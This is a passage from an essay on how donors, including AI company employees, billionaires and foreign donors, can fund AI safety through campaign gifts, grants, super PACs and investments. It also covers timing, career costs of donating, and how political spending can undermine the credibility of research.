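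**A salaried AI employee** who is a US citizen or permanent resident can donate to political candidates, which most institutions can't. In *Coming around to political donations*, jefftk decides to make candidates the main target of his giving because most charitable money can't legally reach them and very rich donors face the same cap he does. He gave to Flynn in 2022 and now looks for candidates who have already won a local election. An Anthropic employee could give shares to charity, where the tax savings and any company match are largest, and part of a salary to candidates. $49,000 would cover the legal maximum for seven candidates.

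Campaign gifts are public and may keep the giver from getting a government job later. Neyman suggests estimating the chance that you will want a federal job and how much good you would do in it, as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress, then multiplying the two. Under this rule, a technical researcher who has not recently given to Democrats should donate $7,000 if the result is below 2%, and a governance researcher should if it is below 1%. A technical researcher with a 10% chance of wanting such a job, who would do 2% as much good as Bores, gets 0.2% and should give. A governance researcher with a 50% chance, who would do 3% as much good, gets 1.5% and should not.

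These thresholds depend on Neyman's guesses about how often officials will hold donations against applicants, and readers of his post disagreed about how serious the risk is. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, thinks large gifts are worth the personal drawbacks for almost everyone. But he advises people who might work in a Republican administration to think carefully before giving to Democrats. He also suggests giving Democrats either nothing or more than $1,000, since a small gift leaves a public record and achieves little.

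**A billionaire with an LLC** can use every route, but can't give a candidate more than the employee can. Most of the billionaire's campaign money therefore has to go through super PACs, the weakest option in the table. Starting new organisations is probably a better use of the money, because few other people can pay for several years of a group's work before it has results.

Leicht wants those organisations to span the political spectrum. A candidate on the right may refuse to listen to a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist may avoid any group with ties to AI companies. If one billionaire openly funded all the groups, politicians could reject them all for the same reason, so it would be better for several donors to back different groups.

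**A donor outside the United States** who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident may not spend money on American elections, but can fund research and most issue advocacy, and can make investments. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026) makes the same division, recommending that Americans support candidates and that most other donors give to a fund run by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. But its case begins with the state of American democracy, not with AI. A foreign donor who cares mainly about AI safety could instead fund research that any country's regulators can use, or advocacy at home, where politicians have more reason to listen. The ranking in the table may not apply to these donors, because it uses American tax figures.

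### Give now, or wait for the new money?

For most existing donors, the Anthropic money expected from 2027 is a reason to give sooner. If the field's annual spending triples in two years and Dickens's inverse rule holds, each dollar will then do a third as much good. A donor who waits those two years and earns 10% a year will have $1.21 for every dollar saved, which will do about 40% as much good as a dollar given today.

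Some work will stay neglected, however. People whose wealth comes from AI shares may be reluctant to fund legal limits on AI training, and a watchdog that criticises Anthropic would lose credibility if it relied on Anthropic money. A donor with no stake in AI could sensibly reserve some money for those projects.

Waiting is riskier for people who hold most of their wealth in one AI company. Stein-Perlman argues that philanthropists focused on the long-term future should move as soon as possible to sell most of the Anthropic shares they intend to give away, and reinvest the proceeds. An employee who can't sell yet could arrange a swap, in which another donor gives to AI safety now and the employee later gives the same amount to that donor's preferred cause.

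New donors can also prepare before they have any money. Leicht advises them to agree on a few policy aims with like-minded people and announce early what they would fund, so that experienced political staff have a reason to start organisations. He doubts that groups set up at the last minute will withstand a major political fight, so those meant for the 2028 presidential primaries need to start soon.

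Campaign gifts have the strictest timetable. Neyman thought a gift to Bores in January 2026 would do a little over half as much good as one in December, partly because the public wouldn't see it until April. Before the last reporting deadline, he recommended giving $7,000, including $3,500 for the general election. The campaign would have to return the general election money if Bores lost the primary, but it would still make him look strong in the meantime. With an 80% chance of a refund, the expected cost of that $3,500 was $700. After the deadline passed in April, Neyman cut his recommendation to $3,500.

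By then he also thought a close result was more likely. But a reader of his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* noticed that his estimate of what a gift would achieve was lower than his estimate for the first day.

### How one route can help or damage another

Grants, politics and investments can each make the others more useful. Research helped California pass SB 53, and a chip-tracking law would bring customers to start-ups that sell tracking technology. The start-ups' profits could later pay for research that no customer wants.

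The harm can spread in the same way. In the table, a super PAC gift has an expected benefit of about $0.77 million before subtracting harm. If the campaign angers one party enough to lower the chance of passing a law worth $1 billion by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is $1 million. That loss in Congress would exceed the gift's expected benefit in the district, and the donor would probably never find out about it.

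Observers disagree about whether the Bores race did this kind of damage. Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI, and that some candidates now refuse to discuss it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) does not present the result as a sign that future candidates would retreat from AI safety. Both accounts could be right if candidates still favour safeguards but don't want AI money spent on their races.

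Research is especially easy to discredit because its value depends on trust. If a donor pays for both tests of AI models and attack advertisements against Republicans, a Republican senator can dismiss the tests as part of the campaign, even if the researchers knew nothing about the advertisements. Some overlap already exists. Transformer reports that Anthropic's head of alignment research was among those who gave directly to Public First's PACs. The donation is legal and disclosed, but opponents could use it to question research that has nothing to do with elections.

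Investments can also make a funder's advocacy less credible. A funder who owns part of a chip-tracking company and lobbies for compulsory chip tracking may be sincere, but will look like any other business lobbying for rules that would bring it customers.

Bad grants can also do harm, because the projects they fund can take up good researchers' time and make officials less willing to meet the next group. Stein-Perlman thinks that funding useless projects and dishonest people is worse than burning the money, though he doesn't give his reasons there.

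A funder who wants to use several routes can limit this damage by keeping them apart. Evaluators and other researchers whose work both parties need to trust should get their funding from donors who stay out of campaigns. Their senior staff may also want to avoid making political donations, even though the law allows them. Anyone who lobbies for a product should disclose any stake in the company that makes it, or sell the stake first.
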